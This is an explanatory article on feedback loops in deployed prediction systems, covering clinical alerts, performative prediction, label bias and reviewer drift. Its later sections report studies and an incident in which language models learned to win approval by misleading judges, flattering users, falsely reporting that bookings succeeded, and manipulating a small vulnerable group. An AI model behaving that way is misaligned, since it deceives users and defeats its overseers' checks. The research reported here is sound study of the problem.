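| | If nobody responded | In the records |
|---|---|---|
| Deteriorations among the 140 flagged patients | 70 | 35 |
| Risk for a flagged patient | 50% | 25% |
| Deteriorations among the 860 other patients | 30 | 30 |
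| Share of all deteriorations that the model flagged | 70% | 54% |

Suppose for simplicity that the 140 flagged patients look identical to the model, and that the hospital has raised its alert threshold from 25% to 30% to reduce false alarms. If the hospital retrains the model on the past year's records alone, the new version gives these patients a risk of 25%. They no longer trigger alerts, so the nurses no longer come, and deteriorations rise from 65 a month to 100. Researchers use the term contamination bias for errors in a retrained model that occur because the earlier model's advice changed the outcomes in its training data.

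The 25% is an accurate forecast for a ward where nurses answer alerts, so a test on held-out records from the same year would confirm it. But a nurse deciding whether to go to the bedside needs to know the risk if she doesn't go.

Measured performance becomes misleading even before any retraining. The fixed model predicts as well as before, but its recorded precision has dropped from 50% to 25%. If the nurses had averted all 70 deteriorations, it would be zero. Lenert, Matheny and Walsh (2019), in *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…*, point out that the better a model and the response to it work, the faster the model will appear to degrade. If a hospital retrains whenever measured performance falls, successful alerts may therefore trigger retraining.

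Keeping the old records in the training data slows the process. If the hospital adds each new month's records to the original five years, the estimated risk for flagged patients takes 20 years to fall from 50% to 30%. But keeping the old records also slows the model's response to real changes.

### Performative prediction

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give a general theory of predictions that influence what they predict. Ordinary training assumes one fixed distribution of cases. They replace it with D(θ), the distribution of features and outcomes that results when people use a model with parameters θ. The loss that matters is then the "performative risk":

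PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over cases z from D(θ)

A developer can't simply minimise this, because changing θ changes both the predictions and the cases, and nobody knows in advance what cases an untried model would produce. The usual practice is to retrain on whatever the last version produced:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) over cases z from D(θₜ)

If retraining returns the same parameters, the model is "performatively stable".

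In the ward with a 30% threshold, the predictions never settle. A predicted risk of 50% triggers alerts, which lower the recorded risk to 25%. After retraining, the model predicts 25%, so the alerts stop and the recorded risk returns to 50%. Further retraining repeats the cycle. Perdomo and colleagues give a similar toy example, in which the outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least ½ and 1 otherwise, so retraining alternates between 1 and 0 forever. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that retraining can quickly become unstable when D(θ) is not continuous. An alert threshold creates such a jump, because a nurse comes at 30.1% but not at 29.9%.

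If the ward shows nurses the predicted risk instead of alerts, and they prevent that same share of deteriorations, the recorded risk is 50% × (1 − predicted risk). Starting from a prediction of 50%, successive retrainings give 25%, 37.5%, 31.3% and 34.4%, and the predictions settle at 33.3%.

The theory's main result says when this happens. Retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

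where ε is how strongly the data respond to a change in the parameters, γ is the least curvature of the loss, and β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change as the parameters or the case change. Each retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ. On the ward, a prediction 10 points higher lowers the recorded risk by 5 points, so ε is 0.5. With squared error as the loss, β and γ are equal, so the distance from 33.3% halves each time.

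Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can fail to converge if any one of the conditions on ε, β and γ does not hold. The field survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) likewise says that convergence is then not guaranteed.

A model can be stable and still lead to worse care. At 33.3%, the ward's model is perfectly calibrated, since a third of these patients do deteriorate. But the lower prediction worries the nurses less, so they now avert only about 23 deteriorations a month, down from 35 when the model predicted an outdated 50%. Comparing predictions with the ward's own records would not show that the original model served patients better.

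The paper proves that, under some further conditions, every stable model is close to the one with the lowest performative risk. But performative risk measures prediction error, not how many patients deteriorate. The theory also assumes that the same model always produces the same data, whereas nurses may respond more slowly after hundreds of false alarms than they did in the first month. The paper's convergence guarantee for finite samples requires a number of cases that grows exponentially with the number of features, which no hospital could collect.

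### A simulation in intensive care

In *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models* (2023), Vaid, Sawant and colleagues simulated how a model's advice can contaminate patient data. They used records of 130,000 intensive-care admissions to the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston, and changed some of the recorded outcomes as if clinicians had acted on the advice.

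The preprint *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, 2022) assumed how many outcomes would change rather than measuring it. It defines the "effective intervention rate" as the share of correct warnings that clinicians follow and that prevent the bad outcome. This rate is 50% on the invented ward, and the researchers tried 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 75%. They also assumed that 1% of the patients whom the model correctly rated as safe came to harm because staff relied on that rating.

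The researchers divided the Boston records into ten periods. They trained a model to predict death on one period, simulated its use in the next, retrained it and repeated the process. After each update they reset the threshold so that the model caught 90% of deaths. At this fixed sensitivity, the model lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after one retraining, according to HealthDay's *No Universally Effective Model Updating Approach Available in ICU Setting*.

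These are relative losses. In the preprint, specificity fell by 39%, from 0.44 to 0.27, which would raise the number of false alarms among 900 survivors from 504 to 657. The AUC fell from 0.82 to 0.74. The retrained models tended to underestimate risk, as the ward's did, and the decline levelled off after two or three retrainings.

That 39% loss occurred at an effective intervention rate of only 5%. Averaged over all the retrainings, specificity fell from 0.60 to 0.48 at the 5% rate and to 0.41 at a 50% rate. Here, a tenfold increase in effective intervention made the loss only about 60% larger, although the preprint describes the damage as directly proportional to the model's use and usefulness.

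The assumed neglect may explain much of this. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients would die. A model with 90% sensitivity flags 90 of them, and if clinicians save 5% of those, four or five survive. With a specificity of 0.44, the model also correctly rates 396 survivors as safe, and if neglect kills 1% of them, about four die. Neglect therefore changes nearly as many outcomes as the clinicians' interventions do. Since the neglected patients had low risk scores, the hospital would have to lower its threshold a long way to keep catching 90% of deaths, and many more survivors would then trigger alarms. Vaid and colleagues say that retraining impairs a model even without neglect, but all the retraining results in the preprint's main text assume neglect.

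Using one model can also contaminate the data used to train another. The researchers simulated the use of a model that predicts acute kidney injury, then trained a new model to predict death on records from that period. Of 1,074 deaths in the training data, 404 followed a kidney injury within 72 hours, so preventing the injury could also prevent the death. At an effective intervention rate of 5%, the interventions changed 18 patients' outcomes, and the new model's specificity was 8% lower than with uncontaminated data. At 50%, they changed 185 outcomes, and specificity was 15% lower.

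Again, the loss grew much less than the number of changed outcomes did. Neglect was too rare in this scenario to explain this, so some of the loss at low rates may be chance variation between training runs. The mechanism is still plausible, and it shows how an earlier system can affect even historical data.

The last scenario runs two models at once, without retraining. If a doctor acts on one model's kidney warning, the patient's condition changes, and the risk of death that the other model computed an hour earlier no longer applies. About 1% of the kidney and mortality predictions became invalid when clinicians acted on 10% of predictions, and more than a quarter did when they acted on 75%. When the researchers counted invalid predictions as failures, the kidney model's accuracy fell from 0.45 to 0.33 and the mortality model's from 0.49 to 0.35. They recommend issuing new predictions after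 every change in a patient's treatment.

They also identify diagnostic models as a group that avoids changed labels. A diagnostic model estimates whether a patient already has a condition, and treatment can't change whether he had a fracture when the hospital took the X-ray. The model can still affect later models indirectly. If doctors use its output to treat the sickest patients first, the link between severe illness and death can weaken in the records.

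### What happened after 100 real alerts

A study of CHARTwatch, the Toronto warning system whose accuracy held up fairly well in use, partly tests these assumptions. In *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, Colacci, Adam and colleagues surveyed clinicians in real time about 100 consecutive alerts at St. Michael's Hospital and reviewed the patients' charts. Clinicians had already expected the deterioration in 36 cases, agreed with the alert in 30 and disagreed in 34. They more often took further action, such as ordering tests or starting treatment, when they agreed.

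The researchers then simulated retraining with effective intervention rates of 10%, 30% and 50%, and found that 10% was closest to what they had observed. A low rate makes sense if clinicians had already anticipated the problem in a third of cases and rejected the warning in another third. On the invented ward, a 10% rate would avert 7 of the 70 deteriorations, so the recorded risk would be 45% and the retrained model would still flag the same patients.

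For CHARTwatch, contamination reduced the AUC by less than 2% at each retraining, but the losses accumulated. If each loss were just under 2%, five retrainings would reduce the AUC by almost 10%.

The most obvious explanation for the gap between the two studies, that Vaid and colleagues assumed more successful treatment, is wrong. Their AUC fell by 9.5% at an intervention rate of 5%, which is half the Toronto rate. Other differences probably matter more:

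- The New York researchers added neglect, while the Toronto poster describes only averted outcomes.
- Their model flagged 90% of deaths, compared with 70% of deteriorations in the Toronto simulation that varied the intervention rate. A model that flags more patients can change more outcomes.
- Their largest loss came at a point where even the uncontaminated model did poorly, with a specificity of 0.44 against an average of 0.60.
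- Specificity at a fixed high sensitivity depends heavily on a few low-scoring patients, whereas the AUC averages over everyone.

The Toronto estimate is more believable for a ward with experienced staff, because the researchers looked at what clinicians did. But it comes from a conference poster about one hospital, and 100 alerts are too few to estimate an intervention rate precisely. Even with perfect records of every action, the researchers would have had to judge whether a patient who recovered would otherwise have got worse. The poster also doesn't show that the losses would add up indefinitely, and those in the intensive-care simulation levelled off.

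### When advice confirms itself

Advice can also make its own prediction come true, as when a bank charges a borrower more interest because it predicts default, and the higher rate makes default more likely. Perdomo and colleagues work through this kind of loop with a biased coin. Their example can be restated in terms of lending, but the default rates are unrealistically high.

Suppose half of a bank's borrowers would default 70% of the time and the other half 30%. The bank charges more interest when the model predicts a higher risk, so every 10 points of predicted risk above 50% adds 2 points to the true risk, and every 10 points below 50% subtracts 2. The model starts by predicting 70% for the risky group, but 74% default. After retraining it predicts 74%, and 74.8% default. Predictions for this group settle at 75%, where they are perfectly calibrated, but 5 points of that default rate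 come from the model's effect on interest rates.

Minimising performative risk would make things worse for the borrowers. In the paper's notation, μ is the group's original distance from 50% and ε is the strength of the effect, both 0.2 here:

- stable prediction: 0.5 + μ/(1 − ε) = 75%
- prediction with the lowest squared error: 0.5 + μ/(1 − 2ε) = 83%

When the system predicts an 83% chance of default for the risky group, about 77% of the group default. The prediction is too high, but it makes outcomes more certain and therefore easier to predict, which outweighs the poor calibration.

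In medicine, this kind of feedback can be fatal. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, consider a model that wrongly predicts a patient's death. If the doctor believes the prediction and gives palliative care instead of treatment, the patient dies and the hospital records the prediction as correct. They simulated this using 31,269 intensive-care stays, about 10% of which ended in death, and a model with an initial false positive rate of 20%.

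With full trust, every false alarm was recorded as a death. Among 1,000 such patients, 180 of the 900 who would have lived receive a false prediction of death, so the records would show 280 deaths instead of 100. This is an extreme assumption, and the researchers call their study a worst-case analysis. In that analysis, the false positive rate kept rising with each update, while the AUC of a logistic regression model hardly changed. The model still ranked patients in much the same order, but it gave too many of them a high risk.

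How the hospital updated the model also mattered. Taking one step of gradient descent on the newest batch, a form of online learning, caused the fastest rise in false positives. Refitting on the past year alone was also among the worst methods, while refitting on all the data, including the clean original records, was among the best. Adam and colleagues note that this contradicts earlier advice to refit on the past year so that the model adapts quickly, which came from a study of the same hospital's change of record system. Over two decades, a random forest updated with all the data did better than a fixed one when there was no feedback loop, but worse when there was one.

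The damage was considerably slower when doctors trusted the model less. Having simulated doctors follow the model less as its false positive rate rose helped with one type of model but not with the random forest, because its rising threshold kept its apparent false positive rate low. Whether real clinicians resist wrong advice is a separate question. Adam and colleagues returned to the problem in a 2022 paper on "error amplification". *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect* (Veprikov, Afanasyev and Khritankov, 2024) summarises this as earlier mistakes steadily reducing a health-care model's accuracy. It also analyses loops in which a model's measured error shrinks towards zero because the data come to agree with its predictions, so an unusually good score on recent records can be a warning sign.

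### Patrols and labels

In policing, a prediction may determine where officers look for crime. Adam and colleagues describe a 2018 study of predictive policing by Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, which uses a standard mathematical model, the Pólya urn. The urn contains one ball for each crime the police have discovered, coloured by district. Each day someone draws a ball and the patrol goes to that district. If the patrol finds a crime, another ball of the same colour goes in.

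Suppose patrols find a crime on 12% of days in one district and 10% in the other. Dividing patrols in proportion to crime would send about 55% of them to the first district. In the urn model, the first district's share drifts towards 100%, because each patrol there adds to its record while the other district's crimes go unseen. This resembles selective labels, with the system itself determining which cases are observed.

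The result depends on counting only the crimes that patrols discover. If residents also report crimes, the neglected district still produces data. Patrols may also deter crime, as Perdomo and colleagues mention. A correct prediction then lowers the recorded crime rate, and the loop resembles the ward's. The urn shows what can happen under simple rules, but a police force would need evidence of how much crime its patrols discover or deter to know whether they raise or lower its recorded crime rate.

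A model can also fill its future training data with its own answers. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, use the example of software that tags photographs as "nurse" or "doctor". If two thirds of the women in a set of hospital photographs are nurses and nothing in the pictures distinguishes them from the doctors, the model gets the most tags right by tagging every woman "nurse". If it then tags the same number of new photographs of women and nobody corrects it, 83% of the women in the combined data are labeled "nurse", so the next version is trained on data that favor that answer even more.

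A model that answered "nurse" at random two thirds of the time would keep the proportion steady. Taori and Hashimoto prove a limit on how far bias can grow when a model behaves roughly like this:

total bias amplification ≤ ((m + k)/m) × δ

In each round, people label some of the new cases and the model labels the rest. If one round of training can add at most δ to the bias, the total increase can't exceed 2δ when people label half of the new cases, or 10δ when they label one in ten, however many rounds follow. In experiments, a simple image classifier stayed stable, but gender bias grew in a model that labelled people's roles in pictures. Generated text became more toxic and repetitive, though less so when the model sampled its words at random instead of searching for the most likely sequence.

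The same thing can happen to the program that sorts referral letters if clerks accept its suggestions without reading the letters and the hospital stores those suggestions as correct answers. Random answers are a poor remedy in decision support. Adam and colleagues argue that clinicians would not accept a system that gave different advice about two similar patients. Fresh human labels are more practical, provided the labelers haven't seen the model's answer.

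### Removing, recording and correcting

The simplest way to try to clean the data is to remove cases the advice might have changed. In the simulation by Adam and colleagues, dropping every patient the model had flagged worked almost as well as knowing exactly which labels were wrong. But dropping these patients improved the AUC even without a feedback loop, so some of the benefit came from something else in the data.

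On the invented ward, this method leaves 860 patients a month, 30 of whom deteriorate. The new data include no patients the model classified as high-risk, so the hospital has to rely on old records for the patients it most needs to understand. If a new treatment halves these patients' risk, the model can't learn about the change.

Colacci and colleagues tested a narrower rule, removing patients who had an alert but no bad outcome, and concluded that it may help. Applied to the new data from the ward, the rule would remove 105 of the 140 flagged patients and keep only the 35 who deteriorated, so the estimated risk for flagged patients in that data would be 100%. Mixing in old records would reduce the error, but the remaining error might not show in the AUC.

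A hospital could remove fewer patients from its training data if it recorded which alerts the staff acted on. Vaid and colleagues recommend this, and Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* repeats their call for health systems to track everyone whose care a prediction influences. Taori and Hashimoto mention a similar precaution at Google, where researchers watermarked machine translations so they could avoid training on them later.

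Even with such records, the patients the nurses didn't act on aren't a fair sample. Suppose the nurses act on 100 of the 140 alerts and ignore the other 40 because those patients look well. If 8 of the 40 deteriorate, their risk is 20%, not 50%, and a model trained only on them would again underestimate the risk. The records also don't show whether an alert caused the action that followed. In Toronto, clinicians had already expected 36 of the 100 deteriorations that CHARTwatch predicted, and would presumably have treated many of those patients anyway.

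Vaid and colleagues tried adding a feature that recorded whether clinicians had acted on a prediction. The models relied on it too heavily and then did worse on new patients. Neither this feature nor removing affected patients fully restored performance, and in the kidney scenario neither made a noticeable difference at high intervention rates.

Another approach is to estimate how well the intervention works and correct for it:

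risk without a response = recorded risk / (1 − share of deteriorations averted)

If the recorded rate is 25% and nurses avert half of the deteriorations, this gives the correct 50%. If the hospital wrongly believes that its nurses avert only 10%, it estimates 28%, and the alerts still stop. If it believes they avert 70%, it estimates 83%.

An average correction also fails when treatment works better for some patients than for others. Suppose half of the flagged patients have an infection that antibiotics always cure in time, and the other half have a condition that no treatment can stop. Without treatment, both groups have a 50% risk. The records show 0% for the infections and 50% for the rest, and the correction turns these into 0% and 100%. The retrained model would then stop sending alerts for the only patients they can help. To avoid this, the hospital would need a separate estimate of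 the treatment's effect for each kind of patient.

### A group without advice

The most reliable way to get these estimates is to withhold the advice for some patients at random. If the ward suppresses one alert in ten, 14 flagged patients a month receive ordinary care, or 168 a year. About half will deteriorate, and the rate measured over a year should be within 4 percentage points of 50% about two thirds of the time. The hospital can give each of these patients a weight of ten in training, as the bank did with its lottery loans. It can also compare them with the patients whose alerts reached a nurse to see how much the alerts help.

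Of the 168 patients whose alerts are withheld, about 84 deteriorate, and alerts would have prevented 42 of those deteriorations. If alerts averted only 10%, as in Toronto, the number would be about 8. So withholding alerts does the most harm where contamination is worst, which is also where the hospital most needs to do it. A hospital could reduce the harm by withholding alerts only for a few weeks before each retraining, or by introducing the system one ward at a time and using the wards still waiting for comparison. But it would have fewer cases to learn from, and the waiting wards may treat different patients.

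Human feedback provides information without withholding an alert from any patient. If a nurse finds a flagged patient struggling to breathe, treats him and marks the alert as useful, her mark identifies a true case even though the records show a recovery. If every nurse judged perfectly, the marks would give the correct risk for flagged patients, 70 in 140, or 50%. But the nurse can't see what would have happened without her, so her mark is a guess about an outcome that is also missing from the records. The Toronto clinicians disagreed with 34 of 100 alerts. If a patient recovered after one of those alerts, the clinician may have been right, or someone else may have stepped in.

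## Errors and bias in the feedback people give

Nurses' marks could be used in place of outcomes that the ward's alerts have changed, but the marks also contain errors. Suppose someone could find out what would have happened to each of the month's 140 flagged patients if nobody had responded, and found that half of the alerts were right. Comparing this with the marks might show that nurses had marked 10% of the right alerts as wrong, perhaps because the patient looked well at the time, and accepted 30% of the wrong ones.

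| | Marked right | Marked wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert was right | 63 | 7 | 70 |
| Alert was wrong | 21 | 49 | 70 |
| Total | 84 | 56 | 140 |

Clinicians marked 84 of the 140 alerts as right, so the model's precision appears to be 60% when it is actually 50%. A model trained on these marks would learn to estimate a 60% risk for such patients.

The marks also hide changes in the model's performance. If a is the share of right alerts that clinicians mark as wrong, and b is the share of wrong alerts that they accept, then

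apparent precision = precision × (1 − a) + (1 − precision) × b

If the true precision falls from 50% to 40%, the apparent precision falls only from 60% to 54%. If clinicians also become less careful and start accepting half of the wrong alerts, the apparent precision rises to 66%, and the model seems to have improved.

The 30 patients whom the model missed are not in the table, because nobody can mark an alert that the model didn't send. If the model had missed 300 patients, its sensitivity would be 19% instead of 70%, but the marks would be the same. Feedback on alerts therefore can't measure sensitivity. A nurse can report a patient who collapsed without an alert, but she is reporting an outcome rather than giving feedback on an alert.

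### Random errors and shared errors

Some mistakes are random, as when a nurse clicks the wrong button, and collecting more feedback on the same alert averages them out. If each nurse has a 20% chance of marking an alert wrongly, and the nurses' mistakes are independent, the majority vote of three nurses is wrong about 10% of the time and that of nine nurses about 2%.

Other mistakes are biased in one direction. Suppose a patient is breathing fast because he is anxious, and this leads 60% of nurses to accept a false alarm. A majority of nine nurses will then accept it 73% of the time, and asking more nurses brings that figure closer to 100%.

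The ward's marks are biased towards "right", so collecting more of them doesn't correct the precision estimate. After one month, chance makes the 60% figure uncertain by about 4 percentage points either way. After a year and 1,680 marks, the uncertainty falls to about 1 point, which makes the hospital more confident in the estimate even though it is still 60% and still wrong.

Even random mistakes can distort a percentage, because they cancel out only if there are equally many in each direction. If 90% of alerts were right and nurses mismarked 20% of the right alerts and 20% of the wrong ones, they would mark 74% of all alerts as right. A model trained on enough of these marks could still rank patients correctly, since riskier patients would still get more "right" marks, but its percentages would be wrong.

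Mistakes that are more common for some kinds of patient can also distort the ranking. Suppose 80 of the ward's alerts are for patients over 80 and 60 are for younger patients, and half the alerts in each group are right. Clinicians expect older patients to deteriorate, so they accept 18 of the 40 wrong alerts for them but only 3 of the 30 for younger patients. The totals are the same as in the table, but the apparent precision is 67.5% for older patients and 50% for younger ones. A model trained on the marks would learn the clinicians' belief that older patients are at higher risk, which is false in this example.

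### Accepting advice without checking it

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a system's output without checking it enough. It is one reason they mark too many outputs as right. When their responses become training labels, the model is trained on the mistakes they accept as if those were correct answers.

Asking people to correct an AI's mistakes can make them less likely to report those mistakes. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues randomly assigned 2,784 people to different versions of a task in which they checked an AI's annotations. Participants who had to supply a correction for each annotation they flagged were more likely to accept wrong ones than participants who only had to flag them. A correction gives a model much more information than a flag, but if it takes more work, some people will avoid that work by agreeing with the AI. Participants who were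 sceptical of AI also caught more errors than those who favoured it.

Even trained professionals can be misled by errors in AI advice. In another 2025 experiment, Qazi, Ali and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases with diagnostic advice from a language model. All the doctors had taken a course on using AI. For one group, the researchers put errors into the advice on three of the cases. That group's average diagnostic score was about 73%, compared with about 85% for the group whose advice had no added errors.

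If a hospital used those doctors' final diagnoses as labels, the labels would be least reliable in the cases where the model had been wrong, which are the most important cases for retraining it. Neither experiment trained a model on people's responses, so they show how errors enter the labels but not how much accuracy a retrained model would lose. The doctors also read vignettes rather than seeing patients, who might have contradicted the advice.

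### Reviewers who change during the day

A hospital that measures its clinicians' error rates once can correct for them later only if the rates stay the same. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a 2020 study by Alshabibi and colleagues of 197 radiologists who read mammograms at workshops. Specificity was 82.74% in the early morning and 71.70% in the late morning. This means that of every 100 women without cancer, the radiologists wrongly judged about 17 mammograms as suspicious in the early morning and about 28 in the late morning. A model trained on these readings would receive different labels for similar scans depending on when they were read.

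Other evidence from Mou and colleagues is more mixed. An analysis of 117,402 reports by trainee radiologists found that their drafts differed more from the final versions checked by senior staff as each working day went on. The drafts improved somewhat around midday, but less so towards the end of the week. A draft can differ from the final report in its wording alone, so this is only indirect evidence about accuracy. Mou and colleagues also looked at 2,571 online workers who had each labelled 200 simple photographs. Only 18 lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy between the first and second halves, and nine of those 18 had failed the dataset's attention checks. Such large drops seem to be rare for an easy task lasting one session.

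Their proposed system decides for each case whether to answer itself or to refer the case to a person. (This goes further than decision support, since the software settles some cases alone.) The best rule is to refer a case when

P(expert is right at time t) ≥ P(model's best answer is right)

If a model has 80% confidence in its reading of a scan, it should refer the scan to a radiologist who is right 90% of the time at 9 a.m., but not if her accuracy has dropped to 75% by noon. Earlier systems treated the expert's accuracy as constant. Mou and colleagues built one version with a separate referral rule for each position in the sequence of cases, and another with a recurrent neural network, which carries information forward from earlier cases. The recurrent version also receives feedback on whether the expert was right about the last case referred to her.

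The experts in these experiments were simulated. For a test with photographs, the researchers used the accuracy curves of three of the online workers who had got worse. They generated each answer so that its chance of being right matched that worker's curve at that moment. Over sequences of 50 photographs, the recurrent version raised the combined accuracy of model and expert from 90.4% to 93.7% for the first worker, from 91.5% to 93.7% for the second and from 93.9% to 94.8% for the third.

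Most of the improvement came from knowing the expert's usual daily pattern. Without feedback on the expert's answers, the three results were still 93.3%, 93.6% and 94.8%. The table shows how much the feedback helped for the first worker, whose accuracy fell most sharply.

| Feedback on the expert's answers | Gain over no feedback, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Immediate and correct | 0.36 |
| Delivered only every ten photographs | 0.15 |
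| 30% of it wrong | 0.27 |
| Three quarters of it missing | 0.25 |

Delayed results did the most harm, because the expert may have tired since they were recorded. An occasional wrong or missing result matters less when the network can draw on several. These differences are small, though, and even the 0.36 had a standard error of 0.21. For the other two workers, feedback never added as much as 0.05 points. Feedback helped more when the expert departed from the usual pattern. When the expert's accuracy unexpectedly fell by 15 points, feedback added 0.58, 0.39 and 0.20 points for the three workers.

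The simulated experts were equally likely to fail on easy and hard photographs. To check whether this mattered, Mou and colleagues replayed the three workers' real answers. The gains over the older method were similar, at 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, although with only 200 answers per worker, the 0.8-point gain could be due to chance.

Their medical test supports a weaker conclusion. When they scaled the weekly pattern in the trainees' reports to the accuracy range of three real radiologists, the changes were too small to alter which cases the system should refer. So they exaggerated the pattern until the expert's accuracy ranged from about 50% to 100%, in what they call a stress test. The new method raised the average AUC from 0.79 to 0.84 on the general version of this test. A hospital might gain nothing from the method if its radiologists' accuracy varies by a realistic amount.

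### When a system learns to win approval

In the cases described so far, reviewers misjudged a system that was not adapting to them. A system that trains on their approval can also learn to produce outputs that they misjudge more often.

Suppose a language model advises loan officers, who approve 90% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. If half of its answers are right, the officers approve 60% overall. Training could raise the approval rate to 66% by making 60% of the answers right. It could also do so without improving accuracy, by making the wrong answers convincing enough that officers approve 42% of them. Both outcomes earn the same reward, so training will tend to produce the second if it is easier to make answers convincing than correct.

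Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with human judges. They trained small language models on two tasks. In one, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a Python program to solve a problem. The judges assessed 250 outputs from each model, before and after reinforcement learning. The 35 judges of the reading task, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had the passage and three minutes per question. The ten judges of the programs were students with Python experience, who had ten minutes and could run their own tests. Judges earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know which model they were judging.

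The rewards used in training imitated human approval. For the reading task, Wen and colleagues used two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. For the programming task, they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem, because they had noticed that people typically wrote two or three simple tests.

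| Training reward | Change in approval, in percentage points | Wrong outputs judged right, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three settings. In the first, the judges' final verdict was wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than random guessing. On the programming task, judges put slightly more effort into checking the trained model's programs, spending 558 seconds, up from 540, and writing slightly more tests. But the trained model's wrong programs often passed all of those tests, and they were harder to read, with more complex control flow and fewer helper functions. On the reading task, the trained model's arguments for wrong answers contradicted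 themselves less often and included more convincing invented evidence.

When Wen and colleagues used the same kind of training but rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their wrong outputs misled people far less often. This suggests that the harm came from using a reward that imitated human approval.

But the experiment made correctness unusually hard to learn. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that it cut the passages so short that about 86% to 88% of the questions could no longer be answered. The reward models never saw the passages. The model being trained usually couldn't find the right answer and the reward models couldn't recognise it, so there was little to reward except persuasive argument. When they ran the original code, the model gave the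 same letter as its answer about 98% of the time.

They then repeated the reading experiment with the general reward model, using complete passages, a newer language model and written-out reasoning. They report on ICLR Blogposts that accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original experiment. When they restored the shortened passages but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The shortened passages therefore explain why the original model failed to improve, but the other changes also affected the results.

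Chandna and colleagues repeated only one of the three settings and used no human judges. They found that the code cut off about a third of the programming problems, which could have encouraged dense programs, but they did not rerun that experiment. So it is still fair to conclude that people are easily misled by a model trained to satisfy a judge who can't check its answers. It is unknown how often this happens when the judge can check them.

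Wen and colleagues defended the missing passages as realistic because human reviewers often lack the time to read everything. That is a weak justification for a company that can give its reward model the full text, but it fits a busy hospital, where a doctor may approve a summary of a 200-page record without opening the record. A model trained on that doctor's approval would, much like the one in the experiment, learn from judgments made without the full text.

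### Approval from a product's own users

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on feedback can encourage a model to mislead people, and that this has happened in real products. They distinguish paid annotators, who have instructions and some time to check, from users, who mark an answer because they like it.

The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI released it on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later because it had made the model noticeably more sycophantic. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published the following week, OpenAI wrote that the model had flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

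The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down marks. OpenAI said that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It said the marks are often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but that users sometimes favour agreeable answers. The company had also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and it thought each change might have contributed, so its account doesn't establish how much of the sycophancy came from the marks.

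OpenAI's pre-release checks relied partly on the same kind of approval. The small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, and the standard offline tests looked good. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update. Meta's experiment with hearts, described earlier, showed a similar pattern on a smaller scale. Users gave more hearts, but scores for helpfulness were lower.

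Users don't all have to be easy to mislead for this to go wrong. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, published in 2024, Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained language models on approval from simulated users. The conversations included therapy-like talks and help with bookings. The models reliably learned harmful ways to win approval, such as telling a user that a booking had succeeded when it had failed. (Carroll is also one of the three critics of the experiment by Wen and colleagues.)

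In one test, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded manipulation. The model learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. A developer who read 50 conversations chosen at random would have about a 36% chance of seeing none with such a user. The researchers tried adding safety training and having another language model filter out bad conversations. Both helped in some settings but backfired in others, where the manipulation became subtler.

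Another language model played the users, and the researchers designed the situations so that manipulation could be rewarded. The study shows that a model can learn to pick out a small group of vulnerable users, but not how often this happens with real users. In decision support, the vulnerable group might be junior doctors who approve any confident diagnosis, and a hospital that looked only at average approval would miss them.

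Some people may also give false feedback on purpose, to gain an advantage or to damage the system.

### What giving feedback does to the user

Asking users for feedback can change their opinion of the system, which can in turn affect their later decisions and feedback. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, showed 153 people a program that appeared to draw boxes around faces in photographs. There was no real model, and the researchers had prepared all the boxes by hand. Participants judged whether each result was right in three rounds of 30 photographs, with mistakes in 18 photographs across all rounds. In half of the conditions, they also had to correct the boxes and were told that the program would learn from their corrections.

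Honeycutt and colleagues expected that people would trust the program more if it appeared to improve after their corrections. In some conditions, its accuracy rose from 70% to 90% over the three rounds, and in others it stayed at 80% or fell. People who made corrections trusted the program less and gave lower estimates of its accuracy, and the researchers found no sign that this depended on whether the program was getting better. Making corrections had a modest effect on trust, accounting for about 5% of the variation. The researchers suggest that fixing a mistake makes it more memorable.

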